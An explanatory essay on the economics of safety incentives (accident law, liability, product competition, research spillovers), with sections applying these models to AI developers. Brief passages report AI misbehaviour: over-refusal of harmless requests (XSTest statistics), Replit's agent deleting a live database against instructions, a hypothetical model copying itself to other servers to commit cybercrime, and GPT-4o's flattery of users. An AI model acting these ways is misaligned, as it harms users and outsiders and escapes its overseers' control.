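# How competition, research spillovers and first-mover advantage distort developers' incentives for safety

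## What counts as too little or too much care

Companies that develop risky technologies, such as drugs, aircraft, nuclear reactors or artificial intelligence, must decide how much to spend on safety and how long to test before release. Care means the money, time or performance a developer gives up to make harm less likely or less severe. A competing company that fears losing customers or arriving second may cut its testing short, but it may also spend heavily on safety because safety attracts customers. Economists and legal scholars have studied both possibilities, mostly with simple mathematical models, which researchers have more recently applied to the companies that build the most capable AI systems.

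A company's care can be called too low or too high only relative to some standard. The usual standard comes from the economics of accident law, a field that the legal scholar Guido Calabresi started in the 1960s and that Brown put into mathematical form in 1973. "As safe as possible" would not work as a standard, because there is nearly always one more test to run.

### The accident model

A firm chooses an amount of care x, measured by what it costs. Expected harm, written h(x), is the size of the possible harm multiplied by its probability, so that a 10% chance of losing 100 counts as 10. More care means less expected harm, though each further unit of care usually prevents less than the one before. Society bears both the care and the harm, and its total cost is

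x + h(x).

Efficient care, x*, is the amount that minimizes this sum. At that point h′(x*) = −1, so one more dollar spent on care would prevent one dollar of harm. In *Liability for Accidents*, Shavell (2005) writes expected harm as a probability times a fixed loss, but the result also holds when care makes accidents less severe rather than less likely. A distortion is anything that leads a developer to choose more or less care than x*.

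Shavell (2002), in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, gives an example of an accident that would cause a loss of 100. The first five columns below are his, and the last two add what the firm would pay if it bore half or twice the harm.

| Care | Cost of care | Chance of accident | Expected harm | Total cost to society | Firm's cost, paying half the harm | Firm's cost, paying double the harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
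| None | 0 | 15% | 15 | 15 | 7.5 | 30 |
| Moderate | 3 | 10% | 10 | 13 | 8 | 23 |
| High | 6 | 8% | 8 | 14 | 10 | 22 |

Moderate care is efficient because moving from no care to moderate care costs 3 and prevents harm of 5. Moving from moderate to high care costs another 3 but prevents only 2 more. In a 1947 case about a barge, the American judge Learned Hand expressed much the same test as a formula, under which a party is negligent if it left out a precaution whose burden B was less than the probability P of a loss times the loss's magnitude L.

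A firm that pays for all the harm faces the same costs as society, so it chooses moderate care. If it pays for only half, it chooses no care, because that costs it 7.5 and moderate care would cost it 8. Society then bears a cost of 15 instead of 13. With these numbers, moderate care is worthwhile for the firm only if it bears more than 60% of the harm. If it stood to lose more than one and a half times the harm, it would choose high care, which is more than the efficient level.

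When the firm has only three levels of care to choose from, its choice jumps between them. Suppose instead that care, x, can take any value and that expected harm is h(x) = 100/(1 + x). Efficient care is then 9, expected harm is 10 and the total is 19. A firm that bears a share s of the harm minimises x + s·h(x), so it chooses x = 10√s − 1. If it bears a quarter of the harm, it takes care of 4, where another unit would still have prevented about 4 units of harm. If it stands to lose four times the harm, it takes care of 19, and its last unit prevents only a quarter of a unit of harm. Total cost is 24 in both cases. The totals are equal only because of the formula chosen, but too little care and too much care both cause a real loss.

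A firm can lose more from an accident than the harm the accident causes, for example when it drives customers away. If an accident hurts one buyer and sends thousands of others to a competitor, the firm loses far more than the victim did. Society loses much less than the firm, because the competitor gains most of what the firm lost.

### What excessive care costs

The most obvious cost of too much care is money that could have prevented more harm elsewhere or paid for something else people want. In the table, a firm wastes 1 on each product or project to which it applies high care.

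The other cost is lost benefits. Shavell separates the level of care from the level of activity, which is how often someone does the risky thing. In his example, a person gets total benefits of 40, 60, 69 and 71 from engaging in an activity once, twice, three or four times. Each time costs 3 in moderate care and leaves expected harm of 10. Twice is best, with a net benefit of 34. Doing it only once gives up 7 of that, and never doing it gives up all 34. Someone who pays for none of the harm would take no care and do it four times. Expected harm would then be 15 each time, which still leaves a net benefit of 11, so a complete ban would be worse here than no restriction. If the harm were large enough, the ban would be better, but people disagree about how large and how likely the harm from a new technology is.

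Spending on safety comes out of the developer's budget, but delaying a release reduces both the developer's profit and the benefits to users, and the developer has no particular reason to count the users' loss. Suppose three more months of testing would prevent expected harm of 4 but reduce profit by 1 and benefits to users by 5. A firm that must pay for all the harm would wait, because it compares the harm of 4 with only its own loss of 1, even though the total loss from waiting is 6.

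A competitor can reverse this. If another company already sells an equally good and equally safe product, users lose almost nothing from the delay, while the waiting firm may lose customers permanently. The firm then loses more by waiting than society does, so it releases too early. The product and its dangers are the same in both cases, so an observer who knows only that a company tested for three months cannot tell whether that was too long or too short.

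### Harm to customers and harm to outsiders

How much a firm loses from the harm it causes depends a good deal on who is harmed. Customers can pay less for a dangerous product or stop buying it, but third parties have no purchase to withhold. Harm to them is an externality, a cost of a decision that falls on someone other than the decision-maker.

Shavell shows the difference with a product that costs 10 to make. Spending 2 more on care cuts the expected accident loss per unit from 9 to 3. He assumes perfect competition, so rivals push the price down to cost. If the buyers are the possible victims and know the risk, they add the expected loss to the price, which brings the total to 19 for the careless firm's product and 15 for the careful firm's. The careless firm then loses its customers without any law. If buyers cannot tell the two firms apart, they see prices of 10 and 12 and take the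 cheaper product. If the victims are strangers, even perfectly informed buyers have no selfish reason to pay the extra 2.

The market therefore relies on customers' knowledge to make products safer, and Shavell expects that knowledge to be good for hammers and bicycles but poor for drugs and machines whose workings few buyers understand. He thinks ignorance can lead people to underestimate risks, but they may also exaggerate a vivid danger, such as dying in an air crash, and refuse products that would have done them more good than harm.

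Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, applies the distinction between customer harm and third-party harm to AI. Customer harm includes a consumer suffering after following a chatbot's bad advice. It also includes a much bigger accident, in which a company uses another firm's AI coding agent and the agent introduces a bug that shuts down a widely used technology platform. His example of third-party harm is a model that, while still in testing, copies itself to other servers and commits serious cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. This last example also matters for the timing question, because delaying release cannot prevent harm that occurs during testing. Care therefore has to cover how a developer trains and tests its models, as well as what it sells.

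### Liability, and what a firm cannot pay

The law can give a firm a reason to take care when its customers do not. Liability is the share of the harm that the law makes the developer pay for. Under strict liability, a firm pays for all the harm it causes, whatever precautions it took, so it chooses efficient care out of self-interest. Under the negligence rule, it pays only if it took less than the "due care" a court demands. If the court sets due care at the moderate level in the first table, the firm's expected costs are 15 with no care, 3 with moderate care and 6 with high care, so it again chooses moderate care.

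Unlike strict liability, the negligence rule requires a court to know what precautions the firm took and what it should have taken, so a firm has little reason to take precautions that a court cannot observe. A firm under the negligence rule also sells too much. In Shavell's product example, a firm that takes due care charges 12 because it owes the injured strangers nothing, and a customer who values the product at 13 buys it although it costs society 15. Under strict liability the price would be 15, and that customer would not buy it.

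Both rules fail when the harm exceeds the firm's assets. Lawyers call a party that cannot pay a court's award in full "judgment-proof." In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) points out that an injurer with $30,000 in assets treats a $100,000 liability the same as a $30,000 one. He also gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that is considering a nuclear plant whose failure could cost billions. The utility may build the plant when it should not, and may then spend too little on its safety.

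If care takes effort but doesn't reduce the firm's assets, as Shavell assumes, a strictly liable firm with assets of 50 is like the firm in the first table that pays half the harm, and takes no care. It needs assets above 60 to choose moderate care. Under the negligence rule, assets above 20 are enough, because moderate care then frees the firm from paying at all, rather than only making payment less likely. This is why Shavell finds negligence the more robust rule for poor injurers, provided that courts can set the right standard.

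Limited assets do not always mean limited care, however. Trout recounts the economist Randolph Beard's point that a firm close to bankruptcy buys precautions partly with money its victims would otherwise have received, so care costs the firm less and might even become excessive. This effect shrinks as accidents become rarer, so it offers little reassurance about improbable disasters. Evans and Gilpatric, whose model Trout also discusses, add that owners of a bankrupt firm lose its future profits as well as its current assets. If the most likely cause of bankruptcy is a huge damages award, the owners may take more than efficient care. If it is weak sales, spending on safety makes bankruptcy more likely, and care falls even below what the judgment-proof model predicts. Trout also cites empirical studies of environmental damage, including one of drilling companies, that do find firms taking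 less care when they cannot be made to pay.

### Where competition comes in

In Shavell's product example, firms in perfect competition still choose efficient care under full liability, because every firm must pay for the harm it causes and none can undercut its rivals by being careless. Anyone who argues that competition makes companies reckless or overcautious therefore has to identify something the simple model leaves out. There are six main candidates.

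Rivalry for customers can lead a firm to spend too much on the safety that buyers see and too little on the rest, since part of its gain is business stealing (profit taken from a rival), which for society is mostly a transfer. A safety research programme is a fixed cost, the same whether the firm sells a little or a lot, so a firm that shares its market with many others has fewer sales to justify it. When findings leak to competitors who pay nothing for them, which economists call spillovers, each firm is tempted to free-ride by waiting for someone else to pay for the research. First-mover advantage, the lasting gain in market share, data or capability from arriving before rivals, makes each month of testing more expensive to the firm than to society. In a race where the winner takes most of the value, a competitor can move faster by giving up safety, and its rivals then have reason to do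 the same. If one company's mistake could cause a catastrophe that also harms its rivals and the public, the company weighs only its own part of the loss when it decides how fast to go.

These ideas come from separate literatures. Work on accident law supplied the benchmark and the analysis of liability, usually with a very simple model of the market. Industrial organisation, the branch of economics that studies how firms compete, covered product quality, research spending and spillovers. Other economists modelled patent races, and writers on AI governance later modelled laboratories racing to build a powerful system. A result from one of these fields often depends on an assumption about something that another field treats as the main problem. For instance, the finding that competition does not affect how much care firms take assumes that a firm pays for precautions on each unit it sells.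 This assumption is reasonable for a guard on a power tool but not for a research programme.

Trout catalogues several of these distortions for frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and argues for compulsory insurance against catastrophes, so he has an interest in finding distortions that insurers could correct, though he reports that the company did not fund the research. He relies mainly on theory and gives the direction of the distortions but not their size. For first-mover advantage, he leaves even the direction open. A race raises total research spending, but safety research may gain or lose depending on whether it helps a firm win.

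## Competition for customers: when the market rewards safety and when it does not

Economists who study competition for customers usually treat safety as part of a product's quality, like a car's fuel consumption. Buyers who notice safety and care about it will pay more for it. This is how Shavell's careful firm drove out its careless rival without legal intervention. *Market Structure, Liability, and Product Safety* (Daughety and Reinganum, 2016) reviews what happens to that result when its assumptions fail.

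### When customers see the risk

In the traditional model, as in Shavell's example, informed buyers pay less for a product that may harm them. If the law makes the firm compensate them, they pay the full price and the firm pays for the harm later. Either way the firm bears the whole expected harm on each unit, so it chooses efficient care however many units it sells. A monopolist sells too little at too high a price, but its product is as safe as that of a firm with many rivals. If this model were right, competition authorities could ignore product safety, and courts could ignore how competitive a market is.

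Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, give the example of a $25 guard that saves a chainsaw's user $100 in accident losses. Informed customers will pay the extra $25, so the manufacturer fits the guard. The paper also describes how real customers reacted to danger. After seven people died in 1982 from contaminated Tylenol capsules, the painkiller's market share fell from 35% to 5%. New packaging and a large coupon campaign brought it back only to 24%. Odwalla's juice sales fell by 90% in 1996 after bacteria in its products killed one person and made sixty others ill. Volvo, by contrast, has been able to charge more for its cars because buyers think they are safe.

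However, customers respond to their beliefs about safety, which can be wrong. Audi's American sales fell from 74,000 cars in 1985 to about 23,000 in 1988 after reports that its cars accelerated suddenly, although a US study later attributed the acceleration to driver error. A firm that fears such a reaction may spend heavily on precautions that reassure people but prevent little harm.

Polinsky and Shavell report that liability to customers has brought no measurable gain in safety for the few widely sold products that researchers have examined. They take this as a sign that market forces and regulation already give firms most of their incentive to make products safe. But the finding doesn't separate the effect of market forces from that of regulation, and it doesn't show that care is at the efficient level. Polinsky and Shavell expect markets to provide somewhat too little safety, because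 customers never know everything.

Even when buyers are perfectly informed, a firm may not take the efficient level of care if harm grows faster than use, as it may with a drug that builds up in the body. Daughety and Reinganum give an example in which doubling consumption quadruples the expected harm, so the last unit adds twice the average harm per unit. Buyers who bear the harm judge a purchase by its last unit, so the price of every unit falls by twice the average harm. The firm therefore loses twice what its customers suffer, which leads it to take too much care.

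### When customers cannot see it

Polinsky and Shavell expect customers to react weakly to harm that is small, rare, hard to trace, slow to appear or deliberately hidden. They also think customers know less about products that sell in small numbers. A fault in a popular car makes national news, while a fault in a local manufacturer's space heaters may get only a brief mention.

Daughety and Reinganum conclude that a firm will spend nothing on safety if customers can't observe its care at all and the law doesn't make it pay for harm. Spending more wouldn't let the firm charge more, because its product would look the same. Sensible customers expect the firm to spend nothing and lower their offers. Customers and firm would both be better off with some care, but the firm can't prove that it took any. Outside verification, including by insurers, can help.

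In some models, firms show indirectly that they are careful. Daughety and Reinganum describe one by Baumann and Friehe, in which customers learn how safe a monopolist's product is only after using it. A firm that can provide safety cheaply then invests more at the start than it would if customers could see its care, so that imitating it would be unprofitable for a firm with higher costs. This only works if customers discover the product's true safety soon after buying, which they may do with a faulty brake but are unlikely to do with a one-in-a-million failure.

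### Taking customers by being safer

The traditional model also assumes that a firm pays for care on every unit it sells. Daughety and Reinganum replace this with an investment that comes before production, such as the design of an airbag. Firms first choose how much to invest in safety, then see one another's choices, and then decide how much to produce. The price that buyers will pay for firm i's product is

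p = α − v(x) − βq − γQ,

where α is what they would pay for the first unit of a harmless product, v(x) is the harm they expect to bear without compensation when the firm takes care x, q is the firm's own output per customer and Q is that of its rivals. Each extra unit of its own lowers the price by β, and each extra unit from a rival lowers it by γ. The ratio g = γ/β therefore measures how closely the products substitute for one another. It is 0 if they have nothing to do with each other and 1 if buyers see no difference between them apart from safety.

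A safer design lowers the full cost of each unit, meaning the cost of production plus the expected harm. The firm gains this saving on every unit it sells. It also takes business from its rivals, who expect it to sell more and so cut their own output, which raises the price of its product. This second gain, called business stealing, does not benefit society. But the firm also overlooks a benefit to buyers. Firms with few competitors produce too little, and lower full costs lead them to produce more.

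Suppose a safety investment lowers full cost by one dollar on each unit sold. With n identical firms, Daughety and Reinganum's equations put its value per unit at

- 1 + (n − 1)g² / [(2 − g)(2 + (n − 1)g)] dollars to the firm, and
- 1 + 1 / [2 + (n − 1)g] dollars to society.

Firms overspend on safety when the first amount exceeds the second, which happens when (n − 1)g² + g > 2. The table gives the values for a market with four firms.

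| Substitutability g | Value to the firm | Value to society | Care |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (unrelated products) | 1.00 | 1.50 | Too little |
| 0.5 | 1.14 | 1.29 | Too little |
| 0.67 | 1.25 | 1.25 | Efficient |
| 0.9 | 1.47 | 1.21 | Too much |

The threshold is two thirds with four firms and one half with seven. With two firms it is 1, so they never spend too much, no matter how similar their products are.

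"Efficient" has a narrower meaning here than in the accident model. Daughety and Reinganum compare the firms with a planner who can set the level of safety but must accept the number of firms and how they choose their output. They think this planner resembles a court, which can judge whether a product was safe enough but not whether the industry makes enough of it.

Firms can take too much care in this sense and still take less than a monopolist would. As products become closer substitutes, each firm's spending on safety first falls, because buyers will pay less for any one version, and later rises, as the incentive to take customers from rivals outweighs this effect. The efficient level falls throughout. Four firms with identical products each invest less than a single seller would, but more than is worthwhile for a firm with a quarter of the market. Correcting this would require penalizing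 firms for making products too safe, which Daughety and Reinganum admit would be strange for a court to do.

The result depends heavily on customers and rivals being able to see how safe each product is. If they can't see a firm's investment in safety, that investment wins no business from rivals, and the firm loses its reason to overspend. A company could therefore spend too much on the crash-test results it advertises and too little on a part that no test examines.

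### Reputation

Customers who cannot inspect a product may still punish its maker after an accident. Daughety and Reinganum describe a model, developed by Ganuza, Gomez and Robles (2013) in *Product Liability versus Reputation*, in which customers buy until there is an accident and then stay away just long enough to make carelessness unprofitable. Careful firms also have accidents, and during the boycott they lose sales and their customers go without a product they wanted. Ganuza, Gomez and Robles argue that liability law reduces these losses, since a firm that must also pay damages needs less punishment from its customers to stay careful.

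Whether reputation is enough to keep a firm careful depends on how much an accident would cost it. Suppose a firm earns 100 a year and an accident would drive its customers away for two years, costing it 200. Cutting care would save 8 a year but raise the yearly chance of an accident from 5% to 10%. The extra risk would cost the firm 10 a year on average, so it remains careful. Now suppose rivals' products become more similar to its own and its profit on each sale halves. An accident would then cost it only 100 and the extra risk only 5 a year, so it cuts care.

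Chen and Hua (2015), in *Competition, product safety, and product liability*, find this effect in a model of competing firms with differentiated products. When the products are closer substitutes, prices fall and a good reputation becomes less valuable. Adding competitors has a less clear effect. If new rivals take half of the firm's customers but leave its profit per sale unchanged, an accident again costs it 100. But if the firm pays for care on each unit, cutting care now saves only 4, so being careful is still more profitable. Chen and Hua therefore conclude that the effect of competition depends on whether one measures it by how closely the products substitute for each other or by the number of firms.

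Reputation gives a firm much less reason to prevent rare disasters. If the same 8 a year lowered the chance of a disaster from 0.2% to 0.1%, the disaster would have to cost the firm 8,000 for reputation alone to justify the spending. This firm would lose only 200, even if the disaster did millions in harm to everyone else.

### When a whole industry shares a reputation

Customers may know roughly how dangerous an industry's products are without knowing which producers' are safer. Suppose five equally large manufacturers make the chainsaws in the earlier example. If one of them fits the guard, the average loss that customers expect falls by a fifth of $100, so every manufacturer can charge $20 more. But the guard costs the manufacturer that fits it $25, so none of them does, although it is worth four times its cost. With three manufacturers, the price would rise by $33 and each would fit the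 guard.

Baniak, Guse and Grajzl (2014), in *Producer Liability and Competition Policy*, analyse this situation and find that care depends on market structure, unlike in the traditional model. Daughety and Reinganum describe a closely related model by two of those three economists, in which firms take too little care if the law does not make them pay, and can take too much if courts award damages well above the harm.

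Zhong (2018), in *Reputation of Quality in International Trade*, offers some evidence that buyers judge producers as a group. She matched American product recalls with import data for 1990 to 2009 and estimated how recalls affected the reputation of each exporting country. A 1% better reputation was associated with a market share about 1.4% larger, and reputation had a particularly strong effect for children's products. The estimate relies on a model of how customers learn from recalls, so the exact figure is somewhat uncertain.

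Firms that share a reputation have a reason to supervise one another. American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, within months of the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Its teams, which include staff from other companies' plants, inspect and grade each member's reactors, and the chief executives learn how their plants compare. The title of Joseph Rees's 1994 book on the institute, *Hostages of Each Other*, reflects the operators' fear that one more accident anywhere could ruin them all. Rees gives the institute much of the credit for safer plants, but it had unusual advantages. Most of the companies sold electricity in separate territories, so they lost no customers by helping one another. The institute was also backed by a federal regulator with the power to close plants.

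The chemical industry had neither advantage to the same degree. A gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, and in 1988 the main American trade association adopted Responsible Care, which committed its members to codes on pollution and safety. In its early years the programme had no independent inspections and no real penalties. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared the toxic emissions of members and non-members, allowing for the size and industry of their plants, and found that members improved more slowly. Companies chose whether to belong, so the comparison does not prove that the programme slowed them down, but it counts against the idea that a shared reputation and a written promise are enough to make companies improve. Each company could enjoy the programme's good name while leaving the expense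 to others.

### When customers want less care

In *Markets, torts and social inefficiency*, Daughety and Reinganum (2005) extend their model to include victims who are not customers. Firms take too little care when these outsiders bear uncompensated losses, even if firms pay for care on each unit, as the traditional model assumes.

Making the firm pay part of these losses usually helps, but it can also give the firm a reason to hold back on safety. A safer product attracts more customers, and each additional sale exposes more outsiders to some risk. If a small improvement in safety cut the firm's liability to outsiders by 1% per unit but raised sales by 2%, its total liability to them would rise.

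Customers can also prefer the less careful firm. Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and Toffel (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, examined vehicle emissions testing in New York State, where drivers choose among private testing stations. Drivers want their cars to pass, and the pollution from a car that should have failed mostly harms other people. State limits on fees left stations little room to compete on price. Across 28 million tests at more than 11,000 stations, they found that stations with more competitors nearby passed considerably more vehicles and were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. New stations seem to have used leniency to enter the market.

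The study is observational, and neighbourhoods with many stations may differ in other ways. But stations lost customers after failing their cars, as we would expect if drivers were looking for lenient stations. The market gave customers what they wanted, but unlike in the chainsaw case, they wanted less care.

### Customers of AI companies

Customers are most likely to reward safety in AI products when a failure is obvious and hits the person who pays. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live database after he had told it to change nothing. He described the incident publicly, and within days Replit's chief executive had apologised and announced a separation between test and live databases. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey of software developers, 46% distrusted the accuracy of AI tools and 33% trusted it, although more than four fifths used such tools or planned to. Customers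 evidently notice this kind of fault, but the survey does not show how much they would pay to avoid it.

Users sometimes like a product more because of its fault. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to the company's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI released the update after users in small-scale trials seemed to like it, even though some expert testers felt that something was slightly off. Such a fault harms the users themselves, but they are poorly placed to notice it, much like customers who can't see how careful a firm is. The episode is also evidence that the market can reward safety, since OpenAI reversed the update within days once people complained.

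Needless refusals are a possible case of too much care. *XSTest* (Röttger et al., 2024) contains 250 harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones, such as how to "kill" a Python process, which means stopping a program. Meta's Llama 2, with its original instructions, refused 38% of them outright. Developers may accept such refusals because a single shocking answer in the news can cost them more than the answer harms anyone, as the false alarm about its cars did to Audi. Business stealing is an unlikely explanation, because users dislike needless refusals.

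Competition for users should reduce excessive refusals, and developers have been advertising fewer of them. Anthropic presented its Claude 3 models in 2024 as less likely to refuse harmless requests. In August 2025 OpenAI introduced a training method for GPT-5 that rewards the most helpful answer within safety limits, whereas earlier training relied more on flat refusals. These are the companies' own descriptions, but they show what the companies expect customers to value.

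The same pressure can weaken refusals that protect outsiders. Suppose one in a thousand people who ask a question would use the answer to hurt a stranger, and the answer is worth $1 to each of the others. Refusing everyone is efficient only if the harm from one misuse is greater than $999. Users who are refused can move to a competitor, but the stranger has no purchase to withdraw. A developer that listened only to its customers would therefore answer no matter how large the harm was, much as the testing stations passed polluting cars. Law and public opinion discourage such answers, but least reliably when the harm is hard to trace to a particular model.

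Customer demand does least to prevent rare catastrophes. A company buying a coding agent can test it on its own work and compare error rates, but it cannot observe whether a developer's precautions have halved a tiny chance of disaster. It also has little reason to pay for those precautions if most of the victims would be strangers. Trout expects an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island to damage the whole industry's reputation, which would give developers a common interest in preventing one. But AI developers compete for the same customers, unlike most nuclear operators at the time, and an inspector from a rival laboratory might learn things the inspected laboratory wants to keep secret.

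## Fixed costs and spillovers: who pays for safety research

A chainsaw manufacturer has to buy a guard for every saw it sells, but a company that researches why its machines catch fire pays for the research once and can use what it learns in every machine it makes afterwards. Because safety research is a fixed cost and its findings can spill over to competitors, firms may do too little of it even when the law makes them pay for all the harm they cause.

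### Why firms with smaller shares do less research

If a research project costs $500,000 and prevents $1 of harm on every unit a firm sells, a firm that sells a million units saves $1 million, so it pays for the project. If four firms each sell 250,000 units instead, each saves only $250,000, so none of them does the research.

In a second example, also with invented numbers, firms can choose how much research to do. Their industry causes total harm of 100/F, where F is the amount of research each firm can use. The N firms have equal sales, so each causes 1/N of the harm and pays for that share in full.

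A single firm that spends F on safety research leaves harm of 100/F. It minimises F + 100/F by spending 10, which leaves harm of 10. Four firms that keep their findings secret are each responsible for a quarter of the harm, so each minimises f + 25/f, where f is its own spending, by spending 5. If every finding reaches every firm, each firm still counts only its own quarter of the harm, so none has a reason to spend more once the four have spent 5 in total. A joint programme that counts all the harm would spend 10.

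| Arrangement | Total research | Total harm | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One firm | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Four firms, no findings leak | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Four firms, all findings leak | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| Four firms, joint programme | 10 | 10 | 20 |

The four secretive firms spend twice as much on research as the single firm, yet their products do twice as much harm, because they all pay to discover the same things. Leaks end this duplication and save 15, but they also encourage firms to free-ride on each other's research. Once the four firms have spent 5 in total, one more unit of research would prevent harm of about 4, of which the firm that paid for it would save only 1.

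In this example, leaks do not make the products less safe. If a share β of each firm's research reaches the others, total research falls to 20/(1 + 3β), but each firm can still draw on 5 units of research and harm stays at 20. The number of firms matters more, since harm would be 30 with nine firms, whether or not findings leaked.

Full liability was enough for efficient care when firms paid for precautions on each unit, but it isn't enough here. When all findings leak to competitors, each of the four firms would do the efficient amount of research only if it had to pay for the whole industry's harm, four times what it caused. An organisation that already pays for harm from every firm's products has a stronger reason to fund research. Trout gives the example of American car insurers, who together fund an institute that develops safety technology and rates how well cars protect people in crashes.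 An insurer pays for injuries in cars of every make, so it benefits from a finding whichever manufacturer uses it.

### When a leak helps a competitor

The four-firm example leaves out rivalry. A firm there loses nothing when another firm's products become safer, but in a real market the safer rival may take its customers. *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, 1988) analyses how this rivalry changes the incentive to do research that lowers production costs. The same equations apply to safety research when a firm pays for all the harm it causes, because expected harm is then one more cost of each unit.

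Two firms sell identical products at a price of a − bQ, where Q is their total output. A firm that does research x, while its rival does research y, has a cost per unit of

A − x − βy.

The spillover rate β lies between 0 and 1 and is the share of the rival's improvement that the firm gets for nothing. Research costs γx²/2, so each further improvement is more expensive than the one before. The firms first choose their research and then their output. Each ends up selling

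q = [(a − A) + (2 − β)x + (2β − 1)y] / 3b,

and its profit is bq² − γx²/2.

One more unit of research raises a firm's own sales by (2 − β)/3b, a gain that shrinks as more of its findings leak. The same unit changes the rival's sales by (2β − 1)/3b. The leak lowers the rival's costs, which adds 2β/3b to its sales, but the rival also faces a tougher competitor, which subtracts 1/3b. On balance, the rival gains sales if more than half of the improvement leaks and loses them if less than half does.

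When both firms sell the same amount q, a firm that decides alone keeps adding research until its own gain equals the cost of the last unit:

2q(2 − β)/3 = γx.

If the firms decide on research together but still compete for customers, they count the rival's gain or loss as well. Adding (2β − 1) to (2 − β) gives 1 + β, so they continue until

2q(1 + β)/3 = γx.

Joint research is therefore greater than separate research when 1 + β is greater than 2 − β, which means when β is above one half. Putting the formula for q into these two conditions gives the amounts of research that d'Aspremont and Jacquemin report:

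- separate research: x = (2 − β)(a − A) / [4.5bγ − (2 − β)(1 + β)]
- joint research: x = (1 + β)(a − A) / [4.5bγ − (1 + β)²]

They also calculate how much research and output the firms would choose if they set both jointly, as a cartel would, and how much a planner would choose to get the best result for society. The table shows each firm's research when a − A = 100, b = 1 and γ = 4.

| Spillover rate β | Separate research | Joint research | Cartel | Efficient |
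| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 12.5 | 5.9 | 6.7 | 14.3 |
| 0.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 10.9 | 26.1 |
| 1 | 6.3 | 14.3 | 16.7 | 50.0 |

With full spillovers, separate firms do half as much research as with none. Because each can also use the other's findings, the cost per unit falls by 12.5 in both cases, much as leaks left harm unchanged in the four-firm example. But the firms fall further short of the efficient amount of research, which rises from 14.3 to 50 because research that both firms can use is worth more to society.

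Working together can reduce research when little of it leaks to rivals. Part of each firm's gain then comes at the other's expense, so firms that decide jointly agree to do less. In 1969, for example, the US Justice Department alleged that the largest American carmakers had used an agreement to share pollution-control research to avoid competing over it, and they settled without admitting it. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required.

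With high spillovers, the cartel does the most research of the three because it keeps more of what the research earns. But it also charges more and sells less. At β = 1, its total output is 67, against 75 for separate firms and 86 for firms that cooperate only on research. The 1988 paper wrongly concluded that a cartel would also come closest to the efficient amount of research with low spillovers. d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) corrected this in an erratum, *Cooperative and Noncooperative R & D in Duopoly with Spillovers*. If β is 0.4 or less, firms that decide separately come closest.

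The model is deliberately simple, with two identical firms and a single number, β, for all the research that leaks between them. In the erratum, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin write that general research, done long before there is a product, is harder to keep private than work on a particular product. They also expect more to leak when products are standardised, and firms with a research agreement can go as far as sharing everything in a common laboratory. A general method for testing AI models would therefore have a high β, while the settings that make it work on one company's model would have a lower one.

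### Learning from others takes research too

Both examples assume that a firm can use a rival's findings without effort. In practice, somebody has to read the paper, understand it and get its methods to work. Cohen and Levinthal (1989), in *Innovation and Learning*, argue that firms do research partly in order to learn from competitors, universities and government laboratories. The ability to learn from others in this way became known as absorptive capacity. If a firm needs its own research to benefit from other people's, spillovers can increase the total amount of research in an industry.

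In the four-firm example, if all findings are free to use and each firm spends 2.5, the industry does the efficient amount of research. This doesn't last, because a firm that cuts its spending by a tenth saves 0.25 and suffers only 0.06 in extra harm. But if a firm that does a tenth less research also understands a tenth less of everyone else's, the same cut adds 0.28 in harm, so the firm keeps spending 2.5. The firms may not start out at 2.5, however. They would also have no reason to change if each spent 1.25, because a firm can't learn more from its rivals than they have found out.

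A year later, *Absorptive Capacity* reported data on research spending by American business units. In two groups of industries, spillovers were associated with more research. Cohen and Levinthal didn't regard this as a direct test of their model, but thought firms' incentive to absorb others' findings might sometimes outweigh the loss from leaking their own.

A company that gives up safety research altogether may therefore lose the ability to use what others publish, which makes free-riding less attractive than it looks. The size of this effect depends on the finding. Installing a program that screens a model's answers takes little expertise, but using a method for detecting whether a model is hiding something from its developers probably takes a team that has worked on similar problems.

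### How much of the benefit goes to others

Economists have measured spillovers mostly for research in general. Spillovers are hard to measure because one firm's research both gives other firms ideas and takes their customers. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, separated the two effects by measuring how similar American companies were in the technologies they patented and in the markets where they sold. Companies that share a technology but no customers should mainly gain from each other's research, while companies that share customers should also lose sales. To check that research caused the effects, the study used changes in tax incentives, which led firms to do more or less research for reasons unrelated to new ideas. It found that knowledge spillovers outweighed lost sales by a wide margin, and that society's return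 on research was at least twice the return to the company that paid for it.

*Have R&D Spillovers Changed?* (Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen, 2018) extended the data to 2015 and included 1,985 firms. It estimated that an additional dollar of research returned 57.7% to society and 13.6% to the firm, a ratio of about four, up from about three in the earlier period. The size of the effect is less certain than these figures suggest, because the link between a firm's market value and the research of firms working on similar technologies shrank by two thirds when the analysis used only the variation in research spending that came from tax credits.

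They also found that a 10% increase in research by product rivals was associated with a 5.4% increase in a firm's own research relative to its sales. If free-riding were the main response to other firms' research, we would expect a decrease. The result fits Cohen and Levinthal's argument better, although a new opportunity could also lead all the firms in a field to spend more at once.

None of these studies measures safety research specifically. The gap between social and private returns may well be wider for safety, because the studies count society's gains in output but not the accidents to third parties that research prevents. The gap may be narrower for findings that customers notice and pay for, such as how to make a chatbot invent fewer facts. Bloom and colleagues also found that smaller firms' research has a lower social return, since these firms tend to work in technological niches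 where few others can use the results. Small AI companies that study the same kinds of model as everyone else may be an exception.

### Concentration and pollution control

If fixed costs discourage small firms from investing in care, industries with a few large firms should control harm to outsiders better. Pollution is a useful test case because regulators collect figures on it. Trout cites a 1986 study by Farber and Martin, who found that firms in more concentrated industries invested more in measures such as treating wastewater and recycling toxic chemicals.

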